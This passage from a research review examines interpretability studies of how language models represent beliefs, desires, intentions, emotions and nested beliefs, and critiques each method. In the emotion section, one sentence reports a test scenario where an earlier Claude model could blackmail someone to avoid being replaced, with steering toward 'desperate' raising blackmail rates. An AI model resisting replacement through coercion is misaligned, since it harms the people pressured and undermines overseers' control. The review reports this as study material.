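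The router experiment avoids that problem by using stories of deception with three colours, in which the nested belief differs from the first-order one. For example, the cup might be red, while Ben believes it is blue and tricks Anna into thinking he believes it is green. Only the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, with worked examples in the prompt, answered questions about such stories well enough to study. The researchers found a subspace at the end of the question that selects the nested belief. It had no effect on first-order questions, and the first-order router had no effect on nested ones. As with the first-order routers, swapping it in from the other text did not carry over that text's colour.

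So the nested question has an effect in Qwen2.5-14B that the first-order question does not. This difference is better evidence than any of the two-colour scores, but it may still have a simple explanation. Steele and colleagues mention that base models can reach 96% when a text states a nested belief outright. If the three-colour texts do this, the model could find "green" by matching the words "Anna thinks Ben thinks", without working out Anna's view of Ben.

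The slot result comes from a tuned 7B model and the router result from a base 14B model. No one has found both results in a single model or replicated either one for beliefs about beliefs.

### Paintings of photographs

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* provides more evidence on contexts inside other contexts, but not on beliefs about beliefs. Besides past beliefs and paintings inside beliefs, it tests pictures inside pictures, and it compares each combination with the simpler context it builds on. Transfer again runs from 0 (no better than a random subspace) to 1 (full effect).

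| Combination | Models | Router transfer, each direction | Slot transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone used to believe | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.90 (14B only) |
| A painting of a photograph | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and one from another family | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.93 |
| A photograph of a painting | Two families | 0.00 and 0.02 | 0.89 |
| A painting inside a belief | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, OLMo-2, Mistral-Small | 0.00 and 0.02 | 0.97 |

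The router tests used 60 texts per run for past beliefs and 320 for the other combinations. All four show the pattern Steele and colleagues found for nested belief, a shared slot and a new router, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of one model. The paper also reports how well models answer questions about what one character thinks another believes. Capable models answered almost perfectly, but the researchers did not intervene on the models' activations for this combination.

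A new router might look like a point against recursion, because a router built from reusable parts should have some effect on the simpler question. The paper explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose the model represents "Ben thinks" with a vector b, and "Anna thinks Ben thinks" with a + b, where a stands for the added "Anna thinks". A search for whatever switches the answer from one to the other will find the difference:

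(a + b) − b = a

If a and b are perpendicular, swapping along a does not affect questions that depend only on b. The transfer between the two routers is then zero, even though the longer representation contains the shorter one. The researchers therefore leave open whether the new routers have parts.

Researchers could test this by taking the part that turns "what Ben thinks" into "what Anna thinks Ben thinks" and applying it to a question about Carol. If the model is recursive, this should produce what Anna thinks Carol thinks, and applying another character's part as well should produce a third-order answer. If the model instead has a separate router for each combination, with no reusable parts, neither intervention should work. The painting and photograph texts allow a similar test because they combine the same two contexts in opposite orders.

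### Third order and above

Few studies have intervened on models' activations to examine nested belief, and fewer go beyond second order. You et al. did so with Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. In their stories, every added name brings in a different event. In the cup story, for example, Anna's own belief comes from seeing the yellow cup, and her belief about Ben comes from the time they saw the cup together. Older tests rarely meet this condition. In Hi-ToM, an earlier benchmark, only 3 of 120 fourth-order questions do, and in 85% the right answer is also the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location.

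At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3's would have been right for a shorter chain of names, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks when the question goes on to Carol and Dan. The researchers took 214 such errors from Gemma and 187 from Qwen3 across the orders and blocked attention to one paragraph at a time. Blocking the paragraph that settles the shorter question had the largest effect in 81% of Gemma's cases and 90% of Qwen3's, while blocking the one that settles the full question made almost no difference. The models had evidently answered the shorter question, using the right evidence for it. Either a recursive procedure that stops too early or a model that has no router for the longer chain and falls back on a shorter one would produce these errors.

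Correct answers depended heavily on the paragraph that settles the full question, but much less on those that settle the shorter questions. Hiding all the paragraphs that settle the shorter questions lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.2 nats in Gemma and 0.25 in Qwen3, which cuts its probability by about 70% and 22%. This may not be evidence against step-by-step nesting, because a perfect reasoner might show the same pattern. For example, what Anna thinks Ben thinks depends on the time they saw the blue cup together, and doesn't change when she later sees the yellow one. Most of the correct answers were also probably to easier questions, since both models got only 10% right when no simpler question had the same answer.

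Swapping single names in third-order questions gave slight evidence for one-level machinery, because information about each name went straight to the last token. If the model built up Anna's view of Ben first, some of the information about Anna should pass through the later names. You et al. did see a weak signal at those names when they replaced the first name, and they caution that the experiment doesn't rule out intermediate nested representations.

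They also built a program that shows what goes wrong when first-order steps are chained. A language model turns the story into a list of who saw each event and who knew about it, and the program then searches this list for the latest event that fits the whole chain of names. When the researchers made the program look up one person's belief at a time, moving backwards through the story, average accuracy fell by 39.9 points. In the cup story, the chained version would start from Anna's last look, when the cup was yellow, then go back to the last thing Ben saw before that, and answer "green".

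Models often make this kind of error, as most of Gemma's and Qwen3's wrong answers to second-order questions gave the last-named person's own belief. But in the cup story, "green" could come either from chained lookups or from ignoring Anna. The two would give different answers if Ben came back again after Anna's last look and found the cup white. Ignoring Anna would then give "white", Ben's own belief, while chained lookups would still give "green".

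## Desires, intentions, knowledge and emotions

Anna may also want the cup to be blue, intend to paint it, know what colour it is, or be upset about it. Most methods for studying beliefs depend on a mismatch between what a character thinks and what is true, so they are hard to apply to these states.

### Each state needs its own contrast

A desire can't be true or false. If Anna wants the cup to be blue and it is red, she isn't mistaken, so there is no oracle's label to compare with hers. Researchers have to compare her desire with something else, such as what happens. In an item from *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), a coach tells his team that they will practise outdoors unless lightning forces them into the gym. No storm comes, the team practises outdoors, and the question is where the coach wanted to practise. A model could answer "outdoors" just by reporting what happened, because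 the coach's desire and the outcome match. They would have differed if a storm had forced the team inside.

Intentions are hard to separate from the actions that reveal them. If Ben opens a window to cool the room, a probe for his intention may detect only that he opened the window. A better test would include a second story in which he opens it to hear the street, or one in which he means to open it but somebody stops him.

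Knowledge entails truth, since nobody can know that a pitcher contains oat milk if it contains almond milk. This makes knowledge a weaker test of what a model has worked out. In Noor's story, "Noor knows that the pitcher contains this milk" is true in only one of the four combinations of story and statement, the one where she sees the swap and the statement is correct. With S for whether she saw the swap and O for the oracle's label, each +1 or −1, the rule is

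Noor knows the statement if S + O − 1 > 0

Unlike the label for Noor's belief, the label for her knowledge is a weighted sum of two separate facts, so a linear probe could predict it perfectly even if the model had never combined them. Answering "no" every time would score 75%. To tell knowledge from belief, researchers would need a character who is right by luck. For example, Noor could miss the swap but misremember the order, and so believe that she poured almond milk.

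### What negotiators want

Most of the internal evidence on desires and intentions comes from conversations. In *Beyond Words*, Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. One of their datasets, CaSiNo, contains negotiations over how to divide food, water and firewood for a trip. The researchers tried to read from a model's activations what each negotiator wanted most.

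They used two methods. The first was a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token of the dialogue. The second, LatentQA, gives the activations from the whole dialogue to another language model, the decoder, which the researchers train to answer questions about them. For the 8B model, the results were:

| Layer | Linear probe, each negotiator | LatentQA, each negotiator | LatentQA, both negotiators right |
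|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% and 21% | 63% and 55% | 31% |
| 15 | 10% and 23% | 62% and 70% | 46% |
| 25 | 18% and 28% | 43% and 28% | 12% |

The linear probe did little better than chance. Its accuracy averaged about 18% across all models and layers, while guessing would get one negotiator right 17% of the time if a correct answer means ranking all three items.

LatentQA did much better, but its decoder is itself a language model with access to activations from every word. When a speaker asks for extra water because of the heat, the decoder may recover the request from the activations and then infer the desire itself. Its success shows that the activations preserve enough of the conversation to infer what someone wants, but not that the original model inferred it.

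The wording is an even bigger problem in the second dataset, which contains bargaining over second-hand goods. LatentQA predicted buyers' and sellers' prices with an R² of up to 0.98. Jafari and colleagues describe these as prices people have in mind, but label them in their results table as prices people offered, and an offer can appear in the text as a number.

NegotiationToM is a stricter test that labels the beliefs, desires and intentions behind each remark. Its "beliefs" are about what the other person wants, unlike Noor's belief about a pitcher. When Ann says she badly needs firewood, that sentence is usually enough to identify both her desire and her partner's belief about it. With the 8B model, LatentQA got all three states right in 15.2% of cases, compared with 17.7% for a model fine-tuned on the questions and about 44% for people.

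### Steering replies with a known intention

Jafari and colleagues also tried to change how a model replies. They chose an answer to a question about someone's mental state, then adjusted the model until the decoder gave that answer from its activations. Three other language models judged whether the adjusted or the original model's reply was closer to what the human negotiator had actually said next. The adjusted model won 67% of decided comparisons at 3B and 63% at 8B. (The published abstract swaps the two figures.)

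The comparison gives the adjusted model an unfair advantage, at least for intentions. The researchers selected human replies with a particular label, such as "show empathy", and steered the model towards that intention. Only the adjusted model therefore received a hint about the reply that the judges would compare it with. The experiment shows that the method can control what kind of reply a model writes. Showing that changing the activations adds anything beyond prompting would require a comparison with a model that has the same label in its prompt.

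The intention behind a model's next reply is also different from an intention the model attributes to someone else. Steering a model to show empathy changes the intention behind its reply. To test an attributed intention, researchers could change the activations that represent Ann's intention and see whether the model predicts that she will act differently.

### Why early layers score so well

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, looked for the layers that carry beliefs, desires and intentions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran a dialogue through one copy of the model and inserted the activations from a chosen layer into a second copy, which answered questions about the speakers without seeing the dialogue. Unlike the LatentQA decoder, the second copy had no special training for the task.

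Accuracy was highest in the early layers and fell sharply later. These are the results for layer 2. A slash separates the two speakers, and the persuader comes first in the persuasion columns.

| Mental state | Negotiation, Llama-3 | Negotiation, Qwen2.5 | Persuasion, Llama-3 | Persuasion, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 25% / 28% | 28% / 25% | 61% / 50% | 68% / 79% |
| Desire | 41% / 37% | 35% / 37% | 51% / 70% | 95% / 70% |
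| Intention | 14% / 14% | 15% / 20% | 42% / 87% | 42% / 91% |

The researchers conclude that intentions are consistently harder to decode than beliefs or desires. This is true of the negotiations, but the intention of the person being persuaded is one of the easiest states to decode. The scores probably depend as much on the questions and answer options in each dataset as on the type of mental state.

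They also suggest that the model works out the persuader's belief, desire and intention in turn, because accuracy in Llama-3 peaks at layers 2, 4 and 6 respectively. Each peak is only about one percentage point above the next-best layer. For the other speaker in the same conversations, accuracy for all three peaks at layer 0.

The peak at layer 0 probably occurs because early activations are still close to the original words, so the second copy can process them almost as if they were the dialogue and do the reasoning in its own layers. The first copy has hardly begun to process the text at that point, so it is unlikely to have represented anyone's mental state yet. Later activations may hold more developed information in a form that the second copy can't use.

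The two studies of negotiation support this explanation. At layer 15 of Llama-3, the untrained second copy in *CoSToM* identified desires only 7% to 8% of the time, while the trained decoder used by Jafari and colleagues was right about 62% and 70% of the time on similar dialogues. The datasets and scoring differ somewhat, but the middle layers evidently still contained information about desires. So the decline in accuracy reflects the limits of the untrained copy more than where the model represents mental states.

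Li and colleagues call their method causal tracing, but it shows only what a second model can recover. In a separate experiment with linear probes, they also find more accessible information in early layers. The wording of the remarks could explain this result, because a negotiator who wants firewood will often mention firewood and give reasons for needing it. A label like "describe need" also comes close to describing the remark itself.

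### Training the early layers

The second half of *CoSToM* tries to improve these representations. The paper calls this activation steering, but it doesn't add a fixed vector as the false-belief studies did. It trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to a model's parameters, in the early layers of the first copy. The second copy stays fixed and tries to answer a question q about a mental state from the activations h. The adapters change to reduce

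L = −log P(correct answer | h, q)

The error passes backwards through the second copy to the early layers of the first. Those layers learn to produce activations from which the second copy can decode the right answer.

In Llama-3, this raised accuracy on one negotiator's desires at layer 24 from 2% to 51%, and accuracy on the persuader's desires at layer 2 from 51% to 99%. Li and colleagues describe this as rescuing and amplifying signals that the model already had. The training could also have taught the first copy to put the answer into a form that suits the second copy. Because the training rewards accuracy, the gains are consistent with both explanations.

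The more useful result is that the trained system also wrote better dialogue, which was not what the researchers had trained it to do. They passed the first copy's activations to the second and asked it for the next reply. They compared the replies with those from five other methods:

- In the zero-shot method, the model gets a prompt and no training.
- MindDial first writes down the partner's beliefs, desires and intentions, then replies. The researchers tested it with prompting alone and with fine-tuning.
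- Full-Layer LoRA trains the same early layers as CoSToM and all the layers of the second copy.
- LatentQA trains the second copy to read the activations.

Three graduate students rated replies in 100 negotiations on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the scores for reasoning about mental states, coherence and negotiation strategy.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.17 / 0.43 / 0.46 | 0.14 / 0.45 / 0.45 |
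| MindDial, prompted | 0.28 / 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.16 / 0.45 / 0.42 |
| MindDial, fine-tuned | 0.36 / 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.19 / 0.50 / 0.48 |
| Full-Layer LoRA | 0.31 / 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.24 / 0.51 / 0.52 |
| LatentQA | 0.19 / 0.34 / 0.32 | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.32 |
| CoSToM | 0.49 / 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.71 / 0.68 |

The large gains in the mental-state score are hard to interpret because the scoring guide rewards explicit wording. A reply gets full marks only if it uses phrases like "You believe that", and it can get zero if it contains no psychological language. A negotiator who understands their partner and offers the right trade may therefore score badly if they don't mention what the partner thinks or wants.

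The other two scores don't have this problem, and they clearly improved for Qwen. For Llama-3, the gain over Full-Layer LoRA was small, and GPT-5.1, which also rated the replies, scored CoSToM slightly lower on both coherence and strategy.

Li and colleagues take CoSToM's lead over Full-Layer LoRA as support for the idea that social reasoning is localised within the model. But Full-Layer LoRA also changes the copy of the model that writes the reply, training it to answer questions about mental states when it will be used for conversation. CoSToM may do better only because it leaves that copy unchanged. Training the same early layers on shuffled mental-state labels would be a useful control. If the dialogue still improved, accurate information about the speakers could not be the reason.

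### Whose emotion is it?

The most detailed work on emotions, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), examines Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model than those used in the other studies of these states. The researchers had the model write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. They averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions, which gave one vector per emotion. They then removed from these vectors the directions that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

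To find out whether Claude represents different speakers' emotions separately, the researchers used dialogues between a person and an AI assistant and varied the two speakers' emotions independently. For each emotion, they built four vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was (the person's or the assistant's) and whose turn it was.

The vector for the person's anger while the person speaks has nearly the same direction as the vector for the assistant's anger while the assistant speaks. The vectors for the listener's anger also resemble each other, but they are almost perpendicular to those for the speaker's. The pattern remained when the researchers replaced the person and the assistant with two generic characters. Claude therefore seems to have one set of directions for the speaker's emotions and another for the listener's, with no special set for itself or for the user.

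Sofroniew and colleagues think, though, that the "other speaker" vectors partly reflect how the present speaker might react, as well as the emotion attributed to the other speaker. If Ben is grieving, Anna will probably offer condolences, so a vector taken from her words could represent his grief, her sympathy or both.

The researchers found no evidence that Claude represents a character's emotion throughout a text. They trained a classifier to detect emotions even when characters hid them or talked about something else. On dialogues like those it was trained on, it identified hidden emotions 76% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing among 15 emotions. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

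Claude instead seems to retrieve a person's emotion when it becomes relevant. In 16 short texts, two people had different emotions, and a later sentence mentioned both people again. At each later mention, the vector for that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The texts named the emotions earlier but didn't repeat them at the later mentions, so the model must have linked each emotion to the right person. This resembles the retrieval of beliefs by lookback, although nobody has traced the steps for emotions in the same way.

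### Vocabulary, danger and feeling

The words of the stories could have revealed the emotions. Claude had instructions not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms, but a story about grief will still tend to contain words like "funeral". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much such vocabulary can reveal. He used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. Averaging these vectors over a story discards word order and involves no language model.

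Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written to the same instructions. Classifying the stories with the averaged vectors gave the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. Decoding an emotion from a story is therefore weak evidence that a model has processed more than the story's vocabulary.

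A few words can reveal an emotion, but the protagonist's label for Noor depends on a combination of cues, so the same baseline would fail to predict it.

Another experiment in the Anthropic study mostly avoids the vocabulary problem by changing only the dose in a message about Tylenol. The writer says that they feel great after taking it, that their pain is gone and that they would like more. In Claude's later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, so its activity depends on what the number means in context.

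But the person in this example feels great rather than terrified, because they don't realise they are in danger. As Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge, the vector follows what an informed observer would make of the situation, not what the speaker feels. It is the emotional counterpart of the oracle's label. A good test of attributed emotion would compare a version in which the person understands the danger with one in which they don't, and check for a separate signal that follows the person's feelings.

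Steering experiments provide causal evidence that the emotion vectors influence behaviour, mostly Claude's own. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and adding "hostile" made it less likely. In a test scenario where an earlier version of the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, adding "desperate" made blackmail more common and adding "calm" made it rarer. These results don't show that Claude uses the vectors to predict what another person will do.

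### How the evidence compares

| State | What researchers have decoded | What interventions have changed | Could the wording reveal the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Whether a character would accept a statement | Answers about a particular character's belief | Yes in BigToM, less easily in the two-colour and painting texts |
| Desire | Negotiators' priorities and persuaders' aims | The model's own replies | Yes, speakers often state what they want |
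| Intention | The purpose of a remark | The model's own replies | Yes, the label often describes the remark |
| Knowledge | Little that separates it from belief | Answers that depend on who could see an event | Partly, since the text says who can see whom |
| Emotion | The emotions of story characters and of both speakers in a dialogue | The model's own choices and behaviour | Yes in the stories, much less in the dosage test |

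The causal evidence is strongest for belief, because researchers have changed what a model says about one character without changing the story. The closest equivalent for knowledge is the visibility lookback, where a swap changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the correct drink. In those stories, however, the correct answer is the same whether a character knows what the drink is or only has a true belief about it.

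The two-colour method that Steele and colleagues used for beliefs would work for desires with little change. A text could say "Anna wants the cup to be blue. In reality the cup is red", and researchers could look for a router that selects the colour she wants. Adding a third colour for what she believes would show whether desires and beliefs have separate routers or share one that only excludes the real colour. The method can't work for knowledge in the same way, because "Anna knows the cup is blue" contradicts a text in which the cup is red.

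## Disabling neurons and parameters

Most of the interventions so far put something into a model, such as a steering vector or activations from another text. Lesion studies instead ablate parts of a model to test whether it fails at belief questions while keeping its other abilities. Steele and colleagues ablated their routers, and other researchers have disabled single units (individual numbers in a model's activations) or single parameters.

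### What a lesion should leave intact

To answer a question about Noor, the model must understand belief, but it must also know what pouring is, keep two kinds of milk apart and follow the instructions. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about models of human reasoning. Any model of someone finding their way through a maze includes the fact that walls are solid, which isn't part of a theory of mind. Damage to any of the other abilities that the question about Noor requires could also produce wrong answers.

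Researchers therefore need several comparisons. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen parts shows how much performance drops from damage of any kind, and general language tests show whether the model can still process ordinary text. The most informative comparison is a task with the same structure that doesn't involve beliefs. Suppose a camera photographs a carton of oat milk on the counter, and the coworker then replaces it with almond milk. Asking what the photograph shows is much like asking what Noor believes after she misses the swap, since both answers depend on an outdated record of the scene.

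These comparisons give a simple measure of how specific the damage is:

specificity = (B_part − B_random) − (P_part − P_random)

B is the drop in the score on belief questions, P is the drop on photograph questions, and the subscripts show which parts the researchers disabled. If disabling the chosen part lowers the belief score by 30 points and the photograph score by 25, and disabling random parts lowers each score by 2, the specificity is only 5 points.

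### A brain-imaging test applied to models

Researchers can choose what to disable by looking for units that respond to beliefs. Harvard Gazette's *Single neurons linked to social reasoning identified for first time* (2021) reported that single neurons in people can together predict whether another person's belief is true. *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models* (Jamali, Williams and Cai, 2023) drew a parallel between such neurons and language models. But a selective response, like an accurate probe, doesn't show that the model uses the information.

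AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, chose units with a localiser, a short test that neuroscientists use to find the brain regions involved in a task. The theory-of-mind localiser has ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories, in which a photograph, map or sign shows something outdated. In one false-belief story, the Garcia family leave a game at 3–3 because they expect rain to stop it, and the game ends 5–3 while they are on the subway. The researchers averaged each unit's activation over the tokens in each story, then selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the belief stories compared with the photograph stories. In a model the size of Llama-3-8B, with 32 layers of 4,096 units, that is about 1,300 units.

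The same method had worked well for language. The researchers used 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words to find language units in ten models, then disabled those units. Disabling language units that made up just 0.125% of a model's units noticeably lowered its scores on three language benchmarks, while disabling random units had little effect. When the researchers disabled 1% of Mistral-7B's units, chosen from its language units, the model continued "The quick brown fox" with strings of "fool". It completed the sentence normally when they disabled a random 1%.

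The theory-of-mind results were much less consistent. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on 620 ToMi items, 231 of which involved a false belief. Disabling the selected units did more harm than disabling random ones in four of the ten models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct but not Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct. They report a highly significant difference for the four models together, but pooling only the models that show an effect makes significance much easier to reach.

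The short localiser may explain some of the inconsistency. A ranking always has a top 1%, even in a model with no specialised units. Each unit's t-value is the difference between its two averages divided by the standard error of that difference. With ten stories of each kind, about 1% of units would reach a t-value of 2.55 or more by chance, so many of the selected units could be false positives. The researchers suggest that the small number of stories may also explain why the theory-of-mind units were scattered across the layers instead of clustered like the language units.

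The two sets of stories also differ in vocabulary. Stories about beliefs tend to contain more words about people, and averaging over every token gives those words a lot of weight. A unit could enter the top 1% because it responds to words about families and their expectations, even if it plays no part in inferring a character's beliefs from what the character saw.

### Arithmetic units did more damage

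In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 11 language models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They used the same localiser but tested the models on three belief benchmarks: ToMi, the FANToM conversations and the longer stories of OpenToM. They compared the effect of setting the top-ranked 1% of units to zero with the effect of zeroing the lowest-ranked 1% or a random 1%, using 15 random selections per model.

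Disabling the top-ranked units did not lower the scores significantly more than either control. The researchers also selected units with a second localiser, which contrasts hard and easy arithmetic. Disabling these arithmetic units lowered scores on all three belief benchmarks more than disabling the theory-of-mind units did, which is the opposite of what should happen if the theory-of-mind units were specialised for reasoning about beliefs. Hard sums and belief stories both require a model to hold several pieces of information and follow instructions, so the arithmetic units may support abilities that both tasks share.

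These results don't overturn the positive finding for Mistral-7B-Instruct, because that model wasn't among the 11. AlKhamissi and colleagues also scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers, while Jamaa and colleagues had the models write an answer, which also tests whether they can still follow the prompt. An average over 11 models can hide an effect in a few of them, but the larger study makes it unlikely that this localiser finds theory-of-mind units in language models generally.

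Surprisingly, disabling the lowest-ranked units did significantly more harm on a set of mathematics questions than disabling either the top-ranked or the random units. Jamaa and colleagues describe the lowest-ranked units as the least active and take the result as a reason to doubt the method. But activations can be negative, so these units may include some that are strongly active, with large negative values, and setting those to zero would be a large change.

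Single units may also be the wrong target. These studies disable units in the output of each layer, which is the residual stream, and information there can lie along a direction that involves thousands of units. Suppose information about Noor's belief lies along a direction spread evenly over 4,096 units. Disabling 1% of the units in that layer leaves

√(1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.995

of the direction's length, so the model would lose almost nothing. Removing a whole direction, as in the router experiments, can have a large effect even if no single unit matters much. A failed unit lesion is therefore weak evidence that the model has no specialised representation of belief.

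### A few parameters in every 100,000

Disabling a parameter changes a connection that the model uses for every text, instead of an activation that arises while it reads one. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters that matter most for belief stories. The journal version, *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*, appeared on 28 August 2025, according to Stevens Institute of Technology. The numbers here come from the preprint. The method has four steps:

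1. Run the model on belief stories and measure how sensitive its prediction of the final word is to each parameter.
2. In each of the model's weight matrices, mark a tiny share, κ, of the most sensitive parameters.
3. Do the same with ordinary web text, and unmark any parameter that is also among the most sensitive there.
4. Replace every parameter still marked with the average of the unmarked parameters in its matrix.

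The sensitivity of parameter θ_i is its average squared gradient over n stories:

F_i = (1/n) Σ (∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i)²

Here ℓ_j is the model's loss on the final word of story j. A large F_i means that a small change to the parameter would quickly make the model's predictions worse.

The researchers tried 25 values of κ for each model, up to 0.005%, and reported the one that lowered the belief scores most. Their headline figure is 0.001%, but the reported values range from 0.0002% to 0.005%. For Llama-3-8B the value was 0.003%, or at most about 240,000 of its eight billion parameters. Because the researchers chose each value by its effect on the same test they reported, their results somewhat exaggerate the damage.

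Changing the same number of random parameters had virtually no effect. This shows that the choice of parameters matters, but the comparison isn't fully equal. In the matrices that compute attention queries and keys, the selected parameters were much larger than those selected elsewhere, and replacing a large parameter with an average changes the model more than replacing a small one. A better control would use random parameters of the same size from the same matrices.

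### Which answers got worse

The tests come from Kosinski's false-belief tasks. In the unexpected-contents stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the unexpected-transfer stories, James leaves his keys in a drawer and his wife Linda moves them to a cabinet. Each kind of story has one false-belief version and three true-belief controls. The table shows average results for 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

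| Story | Version | Score before damage | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected contents | False belief | 49% | 7 |
| Unexpected contents | The label is correct | 76% | 11 |
| Unexpected contents | The character learns what is inside | 88% | 18 |
| Unexpected contents | The container is open | 58% | 15 |
| Unexpected transfer | False belief | 33% | 10 |
| Unexpected transfer | Nobody moves the object | 59% | 8 |
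| Unexpected transfer | The character hears about the move | 66% | 18 |
| Unexpected transfer | The character watches the move | 30% | 5 |

The damage was not specific to false beliefs. Scores fell by an average of 9 points on the false-belief versions and 13 on the controls, partly because the control scores started higher. Relative to the starting scores, the losses were almost the same, at 21% and 20%.

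Some of the damaged models became better at false-belief questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 18.5% to 54.5% on the false-belief version of the contents story, but fell from 77% to 40% on the version where the character learned what was really inside. It apparently began answering with the label more often, regardless of what the character knew. Three other models also improved on this false-belief version but lost at least 19 points when the character knew the contents. Llama-3-8B fell from 66% to 32% on the false-belief version. The damage therefore didn't consistently remove one particular ability across models.

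True-belief stories also involve a character's mental state, so these drops alone can't show whether the damage extends beyond social reasoning. Two other tests suggest that it does. The damaged models were worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, even though this task requires no understanding of anyone's beliefs. Most of them also lost accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

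Wu and colleagues point out that MMLU scores fell most in business ethics and much less in high-school mathematics, and they describe the worst-affected subjects as closer to theory of mind. But business-ethics questions can be hard for many reasons, and few depend on someone's mistaken belief.

The strongest evidence that the damage is somewhat selective comes from perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better). In Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity rose only from 7.82 to 7.86 while the average score on the belief tests fell from 51% to 43%. In Llama-3-8B, however, perplexity rose from 6.14 to 7.46, an increase of about 21%, which is more than the "marginal" change the paper describes. Perplexity may also miss the relevant damage, because a model can often predict the next word of an article from the few words before it, while a belief story depends on connecting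 sentences that are further apart.

### Is it position, or attention in general?

To explain the damage, Wu and colleagues point to rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which most current models use to keep track of word order. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle that depends on the token's position:

angle = p × B^(−2m/d)

Here p is the position, m is the number of the pair, d is the length of the query or key, and B is a large constant. When the model compares a query with a key, the two rotations partly cancel, so their combined effect depends only on how far apart the tokens are. Pairs with a higher m rotate more slowly from one token to the next.

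In the RoPE models, the largest activations gather in a few slowly rotating pairs of dimensions. The sensitive parameters were concentrated around the same pairs, which in layer 2 of Llama-3-8B were roughly pairs 39 and 40. Damaging them also disturbed attention to the first token. Many attention heads direct spare attention to this token, a pattern known as an attention sink, which limits how much they direct to irrelevant words. After the damage, the angle between queries and the first token's key grew from 66.5° to 69.2°. Combined with small changes in the vectors' lengths, this lowered their dot product by about a fifth. Some heads then attended to the wrong words. One head that had focused on words such as "the" and "of" in the opening of *The Waste Land* shifted some of its attention to commas.

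The evidence that the damage affects attention is fairly good, but the evidence linking this effect to position is weaker. A pair of dimensions that takes thousands of tokens to complete one turn hardly rotates within a short story, so it carries little information about word order. RoPE itself changed the angle to the first token's key by only 0.1°, while the damage changed it by 2.8°. The researchers conclude that the damage overwhelms the positional information, but it might equally interfere with how a head matches words by their content.

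The repetition test doesn't settle this either, although Wu and colleagues call it a test of "contextual localization". Its score is the share of the original tokens that appear anywhere in the model's output. A model that returned all the right words in the wrong order would get a perfect score, so the test measures copying more than position tracking.

The other evidence comes from Jamba-1.5-Mini, which does not use RoPE. The same procedure raised its average score on the belief tests from 62% to 63%. Unlike the other models, Jamba also relies largely on a mechanism other than attention, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of RoPE. Even when intact, Jamba repeats long passages poorly, yet it scores higher on the belief tests than most of the other models. Poor copying alone is therefore not enough to ruin performance on these tests, which complicates one simple explanation of the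 damage to the other models.

In a Stevens Institute of Technology press release, Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says that models use patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs". The experiments support the more modest claim that models need attention to work normally to answer these questions. They would also need this if they retrieve beliefs through lookbacks, which depend on attention heads. But they would need the same heads to find out which box contains the coffee, which doesn't involve anyone's beliefs.

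### Sparse but not specialised

The parts disabled in these studies are small, about 1% of a model's units or a few thousandths of a percent of its parameters. These figures measure how little damage is enough to disrupt an answer, not how much of the model produces it. Losing 0.125% of its units can disrupt a model's language in general, though the remaining units presumably play a part in language too.

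Researchers could also test whether the chosen parts are enough on their own, as 72 attention heads were when LLaMA-7B tracked objects in boxes. This would reveal more than disabling those parts does about how much of the model belief reasoning requires. If a similarly small set were enough for false-belief stories, researchers could reasonably say that belief reasoning is concentrated in a small part of the model.

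There is less evidence for specialisation than for sparseness. The sensitive parameters also affect copying and general knowledge, and disabling units chosen for arithmetic affects answers to belief questions more than disabling units chosen for belief does. The best evidence for specialised units is still the four models in which AlKhamissi and colleagues found an effect. But they tested the theory-of-mind units on only one benchmark, ToMi, so their results don't show whether disabling those units would also have made the models fail a matched task about photographs.

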